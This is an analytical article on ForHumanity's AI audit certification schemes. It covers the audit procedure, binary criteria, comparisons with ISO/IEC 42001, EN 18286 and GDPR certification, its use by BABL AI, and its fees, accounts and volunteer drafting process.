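# ForHumanity's standing in AI auditing and the case against its approach

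## What ForHumanity does and how its audits work

ForHumanity is a nonprofit that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence. It is a tax-exempt charity in the United States and has a sister association in France. Its rules are built from audit criteria, each a written requirement that an auditor can find only met or not met. A set of criteria and the rules for applying them make up a certification scheme, and a company that satisfies a scheme can receive a certificate for its AI system. ForHumanity calls the programme Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS). It trains and examines auditors and licenses the criteria to firms that use them, but other organisations carry out the audits and issue the certificates.

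Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016 after 25 years in finance, including running a hedge fund that used AI algorithms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's profile *Ryan Carrier*. The organisation first wrote about independent audit in 2017. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) described a body with dedicated staff for ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, and a "SAFEAI" logo for companies that passed. Carrier said in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity* that ForHumanity was still one person in March 2020. ForHumanity reported more than 2,200 contributors in October 2024 (*EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List*, 2024) and more than 3,200 in 2026 (*Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, where "AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic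 and autonomous).

Those are ForHumanity's own figures, and they probably count sign-ups rather than people who regularly draft criteria. Anyone with a contact address who accepts the code of conduct may take part, and Carrier gave the interviewer the same figure, 2,200, for "members".

### Audit, certification and accreditation

In *Taxonomy*, Carrier and Brown (2021) complained that the AI ethics field was using the word "audit" for almost any close look at an algorithm. They reserved it for an examination by an independent outsider, against public rules written by a third party, on behalf of the people who will rely on the result. Under their definition, the auditor is liable for a false verdict. A consultant who helps a company improve its system works only for that company, and they would call that work an assessment, however thorough. They thought most services then on sale were assessments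 or consulting at best.

Certification is the formal statement, after an audit, that a system or organisation meets a scheme's requirements. Accreditation is official confirmation that the firm issuing such statements is competent and impartial. The UK government's *Certification* (2025) describes an example from outside AI, Britain's arrangements for digital identity services. The government writes the rules, private bodies check each service against them at least once a year, and the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks those bodies.

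ForHumanity's own system has six roles, which Carrier (2021), in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, took largely from financial audit. As the scheme owner, ForHumanity writes and maintains the criteria. A certification body carries out the audit and issues the certificate. The audited organisation, or auditee, supplies the evidence. A pre-audit service provider, in effect a consultant, can help the auditee prepare but is not allowed to audit it afterwards. An accreditation service oversees the certification bodies, and a government or regulator makes the law and accepts or rejects the criteria. A nonprofit can reasonably be a scheme owner, and a draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards lists non-government organisations among the possible owners of AI schemes.

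ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCAs) do the work within the certification body. They have completed ForHumanity's online courses and passed supervised, closed-book exams. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* mentions university degrees and a period of apprenticeship only as possible future requirements. The FHCA credential applies to a person and is not evidence about any particular AI system.

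### The analogy with financial audit

Carrier models AI auditing on the outside audit of company accounts. In 1973 the American accounting profession set up a standards board, and regulators later made its rules compulsory for listed companies. Investors who could never inspect a company's books gained a common set of rules and an independent professional to check that companies followed them. ForHumanity wants the same arrangement for AI and campaigns for mandatory audits.

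The obvious objection is the case of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved false accounts. ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* attributes the audit failure to Andersen's lack of independence. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it was checking arrangements it had helped to build. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (ForHumanity dates it to 2001), which restricted what else an auditor may sell to a client. ForHumanity includes a similar restriction in its licences. It also concedes that determined fraud will always defeat a transparent system, because published rules show bad actors what to get around.

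This is a fair answer on consulting fees, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the auditee still pays the audit fee. ForHumanity's licence terms forbid a firm to prepare and audit the same client "within a 12-month period". As worded, this would let a firm advise a company and audit it a little over a year later, although the list of roles has no such time limit. ForHumanity also contrasts Enron with the "99.99%" of audits that go normally. It gives no source for the figure, and an audit that finds no problems is weak evidence that there were none.

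Carrier acknowledges that AI audits differ from financial audits. An accountant masters one deep and narrow subject, whereas an AI audit draws on law, ethics and cybersecurity, so teams of specialists will usually have to share it. AI also changes much faster than bookkeeping, so an AI auditor's knowledge will go out of date sooner. Another difference more directly affects what a certificate is worth. A second accountant can often recompute a figure in the accounts, but much of what ForHumanity's auditors examine is whether an organisation followed a procedure and recorded its reasons. ForHumanity describes its task as moving from financial audits to "process audits".

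### An audit from start to finish

The Audit Manual sets out the procedure for certification bodies. Version 1.5, from 2023, appears to be the latest edition, although ForHumanity has issued newer schemes and guidance. In a hypothetical case, an Irish retailer uses software to rank job applicants and wants the software certified.

The retailer and the certification body begin by defining the target of evaluation, which is what the audit will cover. The retailer draws a diagram of the data flowing in and out, marks where the processing begins and ends, identifies the AI component, and states the purpose, the legal basis and the kinds of personal data involved. It must justify leaving out any connected system. The retailer proposes these boundaries, and the contract records them. ForHumanity adds that the definition must not be likely to mislead the public. This is an important safeguard because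 an audit with a narrow target is easier to pass.

The next step is to choose a scheme, and one is seldom enough. ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance* presents its general governance scheme as the prerequisite for all the others. An organisation seeking certification under the EU AI Act must also hold ForHumanity's data protection certification if the system uses personal data, because ForHumanity reasons that it makes no sense to comply with one law and ignore the other. The retailer would therefore probably need three. Under the UK data protection scheme, a company that buys in an AI component must also show that the supplier has a separate certificate for it.

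ForHumanity's *Projects* lists schemes for general AI governance, the EU AI Act, privacy law in seven jurisdictions, online safety and children, disability access, cybersecurity, hiring tools, large language models, and the risk management of financial models, among other subjects. The list does not separate finished schemes from drafts. At least the hiring material was unfinished in January 2026, when ForHumanity's *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List 2026* (2026) was labelled a draft release. Official approval is a separate step from finishing a scheme.

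The certification body then draws up a plan that covers the evidence it expects, any tests and the access it needs. Each criterion has a stated type of evidence, which may be a contract, correspondence, an internal log, a procedure manual, a public document or "physical testing". Physical testing includes technical tests, such as inspecting network traffic to confirm encryption, and reading records of past events. An auditor may substitute a method that gives more assurance but not one that gives less. A high-level policy is not enough to prove that a procedure is in use. For decisions, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, papers weighing the trade-offs and a note of the remaining risk.

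Some of the schemes' requirements apply to the organisation as a whole, such as having an ethics committee and an algorithm risk committee. A small company may instead give a committee's duties to one senior officer, through a letter that the certification body prepares. The company can still pass, but the certification report should note that this arrangement carries more risk and is less mature.

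After judging every criterion, the auditors present a report at a closing meeting, and the certification body issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* does not allow certificates of partial compliance. The report has a private version for the auditee and a public version whose contents depend on local law. In 2019 Carrier had envisaged giving companies time to fix problems and publicly declaring a "failure" if they did not, but the later manual leaves disclosure to each jurisdiction's rules. An auditee or certification body that thinks a criterion itself is flawed can appeal to ForHumanity's executive team.

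A certificate normally lasts 12 months. During that time the retailer must keep monitoring the system and stay within the performance thresholds it has documented. A significant change in what the system does or how the retailer uses it requires a new certification. The certification body may issue a warning with a deadline, for example if the system's behaviour has drifted or the company has misused the certification mark. It may withdraw the certificate after a regulator's intervention, a successful lawsuit about the system, a data breach or fraud, but it doesn't have to, so a certificate can remain in force after any of these events.

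### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

ForHumanity's criteria come in three strengths, and all of them require documents. A criterion can count as "met" even if the company did not do what it describes.

The word SHALL in a criterion marks a requirement. Under one criterion in the 2026 procurement guidance, top management SHALL appoint someone trained in algorithm ethics to the team that specifies a new AI system. The guidance is not a certification scheme, but it has the same format. If the retailer were audited against this criterion, the evidence would be correspondence, such as a letter of appointment, and the retailer could not be certified without making the appointment.

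SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an organisation can satisfy either by following it or by recording why it did not and what risk it accepted. Suppose a criterion said that the organisation should have outsiders test its hiring software for bias every three months. The retailer could commission the tests. It could instead record that it hires too few people in a quarter for the results to mean much, that yearly tests might miss a problem for some months, and that management has accepted this risk. If the record is adequate, ForHumanity's manual counts the criterion as satisfied in either case.

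MAY means the organisation is free to choose. If a criterion allowed the organisation to fill gaps in its test data with artificial records, the retailer would pass by recording its choice and the arguments on each side. That choice can make further criteria apply. ForHumanity's 2026 procurement guidance defines only SHALL and SHOULD, and describes a SHOULD merely as a recommendation "evaluated in context".

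Two retailers may therefore hold the same certificate even though one tests every quarter and the other explains why it does not. The private report should show this difference, but a customer or job applicant who sees only the certificate cannot tell which retailer does the testing.

### What binary criteria gain and lose

ForHumanity says it insists on yes-or-no criteria because auditors are liable for their verdicts and will presume non-compliance when a rule is ambiguous. Clear criteria protect the company from that caution and tell it in advance what it has to do. They should also make verdicts comparable, since two auditors with the same evidence have less room to disagree, and leave companies less room to negotiate. These arguments are based on how the criteria are designed, and ForHumanity's explanations of the method include no figures on how often auditors agree.

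The method also limits what an audit can cover. Carrier said in 2019 that a rule is left out of the audit if nobody can make it binary. ForHumanity tries to break grey areas into binary parts or to require disclosure instead, so that the public can at least see which choice the company made. Carrier and Brown use staff training to illustrate the division. Whether all employees have completed a course is a matter of fact, while how the company teaches it is left open. An auditor can verify completion with a log, but the log does not show whether employees learned anything.

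Fairness is harder to audit. The procurement guidance defines "adverse impact" as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, gives 70%, 80% and 90% as examples, and leaves the choice to the organisation's ethics committee. An auditor can verify that the committee set a threshold and that the system stays above it. But a yes-or-no criterion can test the quality of that choice, such as whether 70% was defensible, only if the rule sets a minimum.

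Auditors still use judgement under the binary form. A SHALL criterion requires "sufficient satisfaction", and ForHumanity supplies templates and guidance to help auditors decide what evidence is sufficient. Auditors therefore exercise discretion when they weigh documents rather than when they reach the final verdict, which makes it narrower but also harder for an outsider to see.

Other audit designs provide more than a binary verdict. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that an evaluation should cover outcomes as well as process and end in concrete recommendations for improvement. ForHumanity's auditors may list deficiencies, but they leave advice on fixing them to a pre-audit firm, because an auditor who gave that advice would later be assessing its results. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote independent AI audits,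 uses a scale of assurance from limited to very high, which rises with the auditor's access and the depth of the examination, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. ForHumanity's grading is more limited. Its auditors can record whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature" if the engagement letter includes this, but the verdict is still either compliant or non-compliant.

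## How ForHumanity compares with ISO/IEC standards, audit firms and academic research

ForHumanity's influence would show in official approval of its schemes, certificates issued under them, a place on the committees that write standards, and use of its work by auditors and researchers. The evidence of official approval is weak, and the number of certificates is unknown. ForHumanity attends the main European committee on AI standards, and at least one audit firm uses its credential, although that firm wrote its own audit criteria.

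### Approval under data protection law

ForHumanity has sought official recognition under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR allows private bodies to own certification schemes, but a public authority has to approve the criteria. A national data protection authority approves schemes for its own country. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, approves schemes for the whole EU. A national authority submits the criteria to the board, which has eight weeks to give its opinion once the file is complete, or fourteen if the subject is complex.

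Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that the EDPB was reviewing ForHumanity's GDPR scheme for AI systems and that approval might come in the next six to twelve months. He said it would be the first such scheme to be approved. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2024, because Carrier gave the membership as 2,200 and said the EU AI Act would not apply in full until 2026. On his timetable, approval would have come by about the end of 2025. The EDPB's list of certification documents has ten entries from December 2024 to April 2026, and none concerns ForHumanity.

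This is good evidence that approval did not come when Carrier expected. It doesn't show that the board rejected the scheme, as the board may still be reviewing it. Any approval would be a numbered public opinion, so a buyer who is told the scheme is approved can ask for the number. ForHumanity's UK data protection scheme needs separate approval from the British regulator, which keeps its own public register.

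During this time, the EDPB gave opinions on the criteria of seven other schemes, including those of private owners such as BDO Consulting, an Austrian firm in the BDO accounting network, and TÜV IT, a German testing company.

One of the seven, Europrivacy, already had the approval that ForHumanity was seeking, which the EDPB granted for the whole EU in October 2022. The EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) covers a revised version, which extends the scheme to companies outside the European Economic Area that offer goods or services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour. The opinion also explains how long existing certificates will stay valid, which shows that companies already hold them. Europrivacy certificates last three years, while ForHumanity's normally last one.

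Europrivacy, however, covers many kinds of data processing and was not written for AI. Its owner supplied extra checks for particular sectors and technologies, but the EDPB did not approve them in 2022 and the revised documents omit them. An approved scheme with criteria specific to AI could therefore still be useful.

The EDPB judges a scheme's criteria but does not approve the methods auditors use to apply them. If it approved ForHumanity's scheme, it would confirm that the criteria reflect the GDPR, but it would not endorse the Audit Manual or the FHCA examinations. A certified company also remains fully responsible for complying with the GDPR, and regulators can still investigate it.

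### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Outside data protection, ForHumanity's best-known competitor is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation oversees its AI. A certificate covers this system and not the organisation's products. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that the American audit firm Schellman had certified it under the standard, but this did not certify any of its models.

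ForHumanity's certificates cover individual systems. The Irish retailer in the earlier example would receive a certificate for its hiring software. In principle, this is more useful to someone who wants to know about a single system.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of an established system for checking certifiers. National accreditation services already check that firms certifying management systems follow general international rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. ForHumanity's design also relies on accreditation, so a buyer should ask which service accredited the firm and whether the accreditation covers the ForHumanity scheme named on the certificate.

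### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard can change a company's legal position under the EU AI Act, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor a ForHumanity scheme does. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

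From then on, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system that meets the standard also meets the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A regulator challenging a company that had followed the standard would have to show that the company was breaking the law. A company with only a ForHumanity certificate could offer it as evidence but would have to make its own case for compliance.

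The Commission asked for a new standard on quality management because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, therefore wrote EN 18286:2026 for companies that provide AI systems. They are also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but it is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

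The draft of EN 18286 failed its first vote in January 2026, when too few national members supported it and those supporting it represented too small a share of the population. The consultation produced 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the Commission's decision on the standard appeared in the Official Journal and that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication five days later.

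| Scheme or standard | What it covers | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No presumption of conformity under the AI Act |
| EN 18286:2026 | The quality management system of an AI provider | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
| Europrivacy | Processing of personal data | Approved way to help demonstrate GDPR compliance |
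| ForHumanity's EU AI Act scheme | An AI system and parts of the organisation behind it | No presumption of conformity under the AI Act |

This leaves some room for a private scheme, at least for now. EN 18286 covers only quality management, and the Commission has also requested standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. As of February 2026, the drafts on risk management, bias and data quality had not gone out for public consultation. Where no harmonised standard exists, a company can use ForHumanity's criteria as a detailed checklist, but they are ForHumanity's own reading of the Act. Carrier said that its contributors had studied the text for two or three hours every week since April 2021, and that the scheme follows the law's intent "at least as far as we interpret it".

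ForHumanity could also build EN 18286 into its own criteria. The presumption would then come from meeting the standard, and the certificate would be evidence that an outsider had checked. But companies have less reason to hurry than they did. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

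### ForHumanity in the European standards committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. ForHumanity takes part in its meetings. An earlier edition of ETUC's newsletter (2025) lists ForHumanity among the nonprofits at the committee's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, along with Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. The plenary had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The newsletter says other nonprofits, such as SaferAI, came as members of national delegations. ForHumanity therefore seems to have attended in its own name.

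If ForHumanity attends the committee's meetings, it probably has the status of a partner or liaison organisation. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, says that 17 organisations have this status and that liaison organisations can comment on drafts. Only the national members' votes decide the outcome. The drafts are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether any of ForHumanity's comments changed a standard. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for this work to become more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. Attendance shows that ForHumanity has access to the committee, but it is only weak evidence of influence.

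### Use by audit firms

The best evidence that auditors use ForHumanity's work comes from BABL AI, an Iowa company that audits hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. In *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, BABL AI says its auditors hold ForHumanity's credential for these audits. They also follow ForHumanity's code of ethics, an American standard on audit evidence and an international standard on assurance work.

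BABL AI first asks a prospective client whether it has tested its tool enough to qualify for an audit. The client then uploads documents, and the auditors interview its employees, watch some of the bias calculations and inspect samples of the test data and results. They check the client's testing without repeating all of it. BABL AI admits that a client could still lie or alter its results without the auditors detecting it.

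BABL AI uses its own criteria in these audits, although ForHumanity had published criteria for the New York law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), whose six authors all worked at BABL AI, sets out the firm's criteria. Eight main criteria cover the statistical analysis of bias, three cover who in the company is responsible for it, and three cover risk assessment. BABL AI also has a verdict of "Minor Remediations" between pass and fail, which ForHumanity's method doesn't allow. The firm used ForHumanity's training and ethics code but not its main product, the audit criteria.

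ForHumanity and BABL AI are also closely connected. Shea Brown of BABL AI, one of Lam's co-authors, wrote *Taxonomy* with Carrier and helped to write ForHumanity's guide to the New York law. BABL AI's use of the credential shows that a working audit firm found it worth having, but is weak evidence of its reputation among firms without such ties.

It is not clear how many certificates other firms have issued under ForHumanity's schemes. When the AI Data & Analytics Network asked Carrier for tangible results, he mentioned the EDPB review, "numerous groups" that license the criteria, and more than 1,600 people who had joined the training centre, but gave no number of audits or certificates. Licensees may use the criteria only to prepare for compliance, and people can join a course without finishing it, so neither measure shows how many systems have been audited. BABL AI can point to published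 results, such as its New York audit of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI.

Established firms can also enter this market without a ForHumanity licence, so a client that wants a recognised name can hire one of them instead. Schellman certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and BDO Consulting has written its own data protection criteria.

ForHumanity's strictness may also deter firms. Lam and colleagues warn of opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. Little prevents this in AI auditing, so an audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business to one that does not. Their point is about auditors in general, but it probably applies to ForHumanity, which refuses partial certificates and restricts firms from both advising and auditing the same client. This supports ForHumanity's case for making audits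 compulsory under common rules, but it is also a reason to expect few certificates while audits remain voluntary.

### Academic research on audits

Gregory Falco, Carrier and other colleagues published *Governing AI safety through independent audits* in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. They argued that the many published principles for AI were often too costly to put into practice and enforce, and proposed independent audits as a more practical way to govern highly automated systems. Developers would assess risks in advance, keep audit trails of their systems' operation, and follow the rules of each jurisdiction. This proposal is close to ForHumanity's own programme, but the paper did not test whether such audits make systems safer.

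Lam and colleagues give a more detailed procedure, which they call a criterion audit. As in a ForHumanity audit, an independent auditor checks an AI system against public, unambiguous criteria. The auditor studies the system and its setting, reviews the client's documents, checks that the evidence is true, publishes a report and certifies the result.

The researchers cite ForHumanity's Audit Manual among earlier work that borrows from financial auditing, and its courses among the first training programmes for AI auditors. They also list its New York criteria and ISO/IEC 42001, then only months old, among sets of criteria that independent bodies had written but industry had not yet widely adopted. So researchers in this field know ForHumanity's work, although these researchers came from a firm that already used it.

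An auditor can test a system directly or check tests that the client has already done. Lam and colleagues designed their procedure around checking the client's tests, because this is quicker for large companies and because auditors who run their own tests are badly placed to judge them impartially. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. ForHumanity's audits also rely heavily on the client's records, so they have the same advantages and the same risk of rubber-stamping.

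Lam and colleagues want every report to show publicly whether the system met each criterion, whereas ForHumanity leaves that disclosure to local law.

Lam and colleagues also have the auditor judge the client's reasons. Under one of the New York criteria, a company must justify what it counts as a good outcome for an applicant. The auditor then considers whether interviews or job offers are the better basis for comparing groups. A specialist could reject a poor justification even if the company had documented it fully. This assesses the quality of a decision more directly than checking that a committee made one, but two specialists could disagree, and the paper includes no figures on how often they do.

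Lam and colleagues acknowledge that BABL AI has a commercial interest in the spread of audits. Their evidence is a worked example and their experience as auditors. They did not measure whether audited hiring tools discriminate less than unaudited ones.

Other researchers and journalists test AI systems from outside, often without the company's cooperation. They want to find faults and create public pressure to fix them, whereas a compliance audit is meant to give customers and regulators justified confidence. Lam and colleagues don't count these outside tests as audits in the conventional sense, because the testers lack proper access to the system. But the testers have the advantage of choosing their own questions, and the company doesn't pay them.

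In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave 1,270 photographs of faces to three commercial systems that classified people as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only the photographs and ordinary access to the services. A ForHumanity auditor would have started with the companies' records of how they chose their test data and who approved the remaining risk. That could reveal a careless process before a product's release, which outsiders can rarely do. Outsiders also can't easily test software that a company runs only on its own network, such as the retailer's system for ranking job applicants.

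## Who writes the criteria and who pays for them

A certificate can be no better than the criteria behind it, so it matters who wrote them and who stood to gain from their requirements. ForHumanity's drafting rules show who can change the criteria, and its fee terms and accounts show whose money it depends on. Outsiders can check much of this themselves, because ForHumanity publishes its rules and, as an American charity, has to file a yearly tax return.

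These records are relevant to the criticisms that ForHumanity sells exams and licences for criteria it writes itself, and that it relies on volunteers for much of the writing. Both criticisms are based on general concerns about certification, not on evidence that anyone has changed a ForHumanity criterion for money.

### Which courses, exams and licences cost money

ForHumanity trains auditors through an online school, ForHumanity University. Every FHCA must take its foundation course, which ForHumanity promised would always be free when the school opened in January 2022. The first round of courses on UK data protection and the Children's Code (the British rules for online services that children use) was also free. After that, ForHumanity planned to charge for a combined class and exam, with discounts for students. It has charged for certification exams from the start, but its description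 of the courses doesn't list prices.

The criteria are free to read. Anyone may copy them for non-commercial purposes with attribution, but may not publish an altered version. A firm that uses a scheme to earn money from a client needs a licence, and ForHumanity offers four types: for audit and pre-audit firms, for makers of software tools, for commercial teachers, and for universities. On this wording, the Irish retailer from the earlier example could use the criteria to organise its own records without a licence. Its consultant, its auditor, and the supplier of any compliance software built on the criteria would each need one.

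Licensees owe ForHumanity a fee when their clients pay them. The terms are the same for every comparable licensee and are not negotiable, which should stop a large firm from bargaining for weaker independence rules. A licensee must also employ FHCAs, so each new audit firm brings ForHumanity exam fees as well as licence fees.

### The incentive to expand the criteria

ForHumanity therefore earns more when its criteria apply to more systems and take more training to use. Each new scheme can add a course, an exam and licence fees. Requiring a company to hold several certificates at once also increases ForHumanity's income.

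Some requirements also create demand for training inside the audited company. ForHumanity expects design teams, committee members and senior managers to spend at least two to three hours a year on awareness courses. One covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. ForHumanity sets the learning objectives, and other providers supply the courses and may need a licence to teach them commercially. The 2026 procurement guidance requires a company to appoint someone trained in algorithm ethics, a subject in which ForHumanity sells a certification. Another provider's training could presumably satisfy that criterion.

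These rules have ordinary reasons behind them. ForHumanity traces the automation bias course to the EU AI Act, and it is hard to object to ethics training for people who make ethical choices. The incentive is also limited, because criteria that few companies can meet will not bring in many fees. ForHumanity would gain most from criteria that are broad and intricate but not very hard to pass. A reviewer can look for this pattern in a scheme, especially where a company needs a trained specialist to interpret a requirement that it can then satisfy with a document.

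The same income could affect how strictly ForHumanity supervises its licensees, because taking action against a busy audit firm would reduce its own revenue. ForHumanity can select licensees' audit reports and working papers for inspection, and its Ethics Committee oversees individual auditors. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* requires these auditors to report conflicts of interest and warns that they may lose the credential if they conceal one.

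### What ISO/IEC 17024 asks of bodies that train and certify

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. It treats training and certification within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality, which the body must control but need not remove. A new edition came out on 1 April 2026 (European Accreditation, *Publication of the new international standards*, 2026). The 2012 edition still matters because IAS, an American accreditation service, gives the bodies it accredits until 27 March 2029 to switch (IAS, *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy*, 2026).

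ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of the new edition, sets out the safeguards. The body must:

- keep a record of the threat and of how it eliminates or minimises it;
- keep certification independent of training;
- avoid suggesting that its own students have an advantage;
- accept equivalent training from elsewhere, where it exists;
- keep trainers from examining or supervising their own students, unless it can show that it controls the conflict.

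The last safeguard used to be stricter. The 2012 text in ANSI (2012) required two years between training a candidate and examining that person, though a body could shorten the gap if it showed that doing so did no harm. PJLA's *New 17024* (2026), slides from an accreditation body, describes the separation as "now evidence-based, not rule-based".

ForHumanity meets some of these conditions better than others. Its exams are closed-book and supervised. Candidates must take ForHumanity's own foundation course and score at least 70% on its quizzes before they can sit an exam. But the course is free and teaches ForHumanity's own method, so an equivalent course may not exist. The Audit Manual does not specify whether the lecturers or other people set and mark the exams. It also contains no record of the threat that training poses to impartiality.

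ForHumanity's own design calls for a government-approved accreditation service to regularly review both the scheme owner and its certification of individuals. ForHumanity calls the FHCA the "gold standard" among its certifications, but its description of the credential does not mention the ISO/IEC 17024 standard. An employer who wants independent confirmation can ask whether any service has accredited ForHumanity to certify people. Such accreditation would resolve only part of the conflict, because ISO/IEC 17024 covers training and examining people, not writing criteria for AI systems.

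### ForHumanity's accounts

ISO/IEC 17024 also requires a certification body to have enough money to operate and to cover its liabilities. ForHumanity would find this hard to demonstrate from its American accounts. ForHumanity Inc., the American charity, took in $29,137 in 2024 and spent $63,369, according to its tax return data on Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' tax data. Its assets fell from $36,950 to $2,718, which would cover about 16 days at the same rate of spending.

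| Year | Programme services | Contributions | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $17,000 | $13,450 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $23,041 | $13,002 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $25,124 | $70,000 | $95,124 |
| 2024 | $17,137 | $12,000 | $29,137 |

Programme services are what a charity charges for in the course of its work, so this column probably includes exam and licence fees, which the return does not separate. The return also leaves out ForHumanity Europe, the French association, so the whole organisation may be better off than these figures suggest. American charities can keep donors' names out of the public version of a return, so outsiders can't tell whether an audit firm or a company seeking certification gave any of the $70,000 in 2023. ForHumanity submitted the 2024 return only in November 2025, so its figures for 2025 may also come late. Anyone planning to depend on a scheme for several years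 has reason to ask for them.

ForHumanity's main defence against the charge of self-interest is that other firms carry out the audits. This removes the most direct conflict, because ForHumanity is not paid to approve a particular company. But ForHumanity still has an interest in making schemes broader, which arises before any audit begins.

The accounts provide a better defence. ForHumanity earned $82,302 from its programmes over four years. Its programme income in 2024 was less than the $40,000 it paid Carrier, which works out at about $13 an hour for the 60-hour week reported on its return. The four other directors received nothing. If ForHumanity designed its criteria to make money, it has not succeeded. Still, programme services supplied 59% of its income in 2024, and an organisation this short of money may find even a small fee hard to turn down. ForHumanity also campaigns for compulsory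 audits, which could make a fee on each audit a large source of income.

For now, the greater risk to a certificate holder is that ForHumanity runs out of money. Its schemes cover many laws in several jurisdictions, and someone has to revise them when those laws change, as the EU AI Act did in July 2026. If ForHumanity closed, the ban on altered versions would leave licensees with criteria that no one else had clear permission to update and republish.

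### How volunteers write the criteria

The accounts leave out ForHumanity's largest resource, the unpaid work of its contributors. New contributors register, attend a welcome meeting and get access to the Slack workspace. They then discuss drafts and suggest changes, guided by Fellows, volunteers with a record of exceptional commitment. According to ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards*, an undated set of terms, the audit rules appear on its website and in a shared Google spreadsheet.

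Contributors can comment, but the board decides. Under the same terms, it votes on the audit standards every quarter. The 2024 return lists Carrier as president, along with four directors who each worked about four hours a week. One of the directors, Adam Leon Smith, has also written about the drafting of EN 18286. If a regulator has approved a scheme, ForHumanity must submit any changes to that regulator, which makes the final decision. For every other scheme, ForHumanity sets the date changes take effect. ForHumanity calls its deliberations "clear and transparent", but the Audit Manual does not explain how drafters settle disagreements or whether they must answer comments.

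ForHumanity also handles appeals against its criteria internally. The executive director answers each appeal and may ask a small committee of Fellows to review it. A successful appeal lasts for one year, and only ForHumanity can extend it.

ForHumanity Inc. owns the finished text. Under its *Code of Conduct*, contributors donate their time and comments unless a contract provides otherwise, and ForHumanity may license the result to audit firms and consultants. A volunteer who later wants to audit clients against criteria they helped write would therefore have to work under a licence.

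Either the executive director or the board can exclude a contributor. The grounds include slurs, but also late delivery of promised work, "failure to yield" to other participants, and mocking ForHumanity's staff or volunteers. An excluded person may appeal to whichever of the two did not make the decision. For serious breaches, the executive director decides in consultation with the board, so the board may hear an appeal against a decision it helped make. Most volunteer projects need a way to remove disruptive people, and there is no sign that ForHumanity has used this power against critics, but a contributor who strongly opposes a criterion has no independent body to turn to.

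ForHumanity's count of contributors rose from more than 1,500 in the 2023 manual to more than 2,200 in October 2024, but its programme income fell by about a third between those two years. The count probably measures sign-ups. It would be more useful to know how many people edited a particular scheme in the past year and what qualifications they have. For the GDPR scheme, for example, a buyer would want to know whether any of them practised data protection law.

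Open membership lets a disability campaigner or a junior engineer comment without an employer's backing, and they may notice a problem that lawyers miss. But volunteers are not a representative sample of the people AI systems affect. They need spare time and an interest in audit rules, and some hope to work as auditors. Shea Brown of BABL AI, for instance, helped write the guide to a law under which his firm sells audits. His experience probably improved the guide, but his involvement shows that commercial interests can enter through volunteers. The Code of Conduct does not require contributors to declare who employs them.

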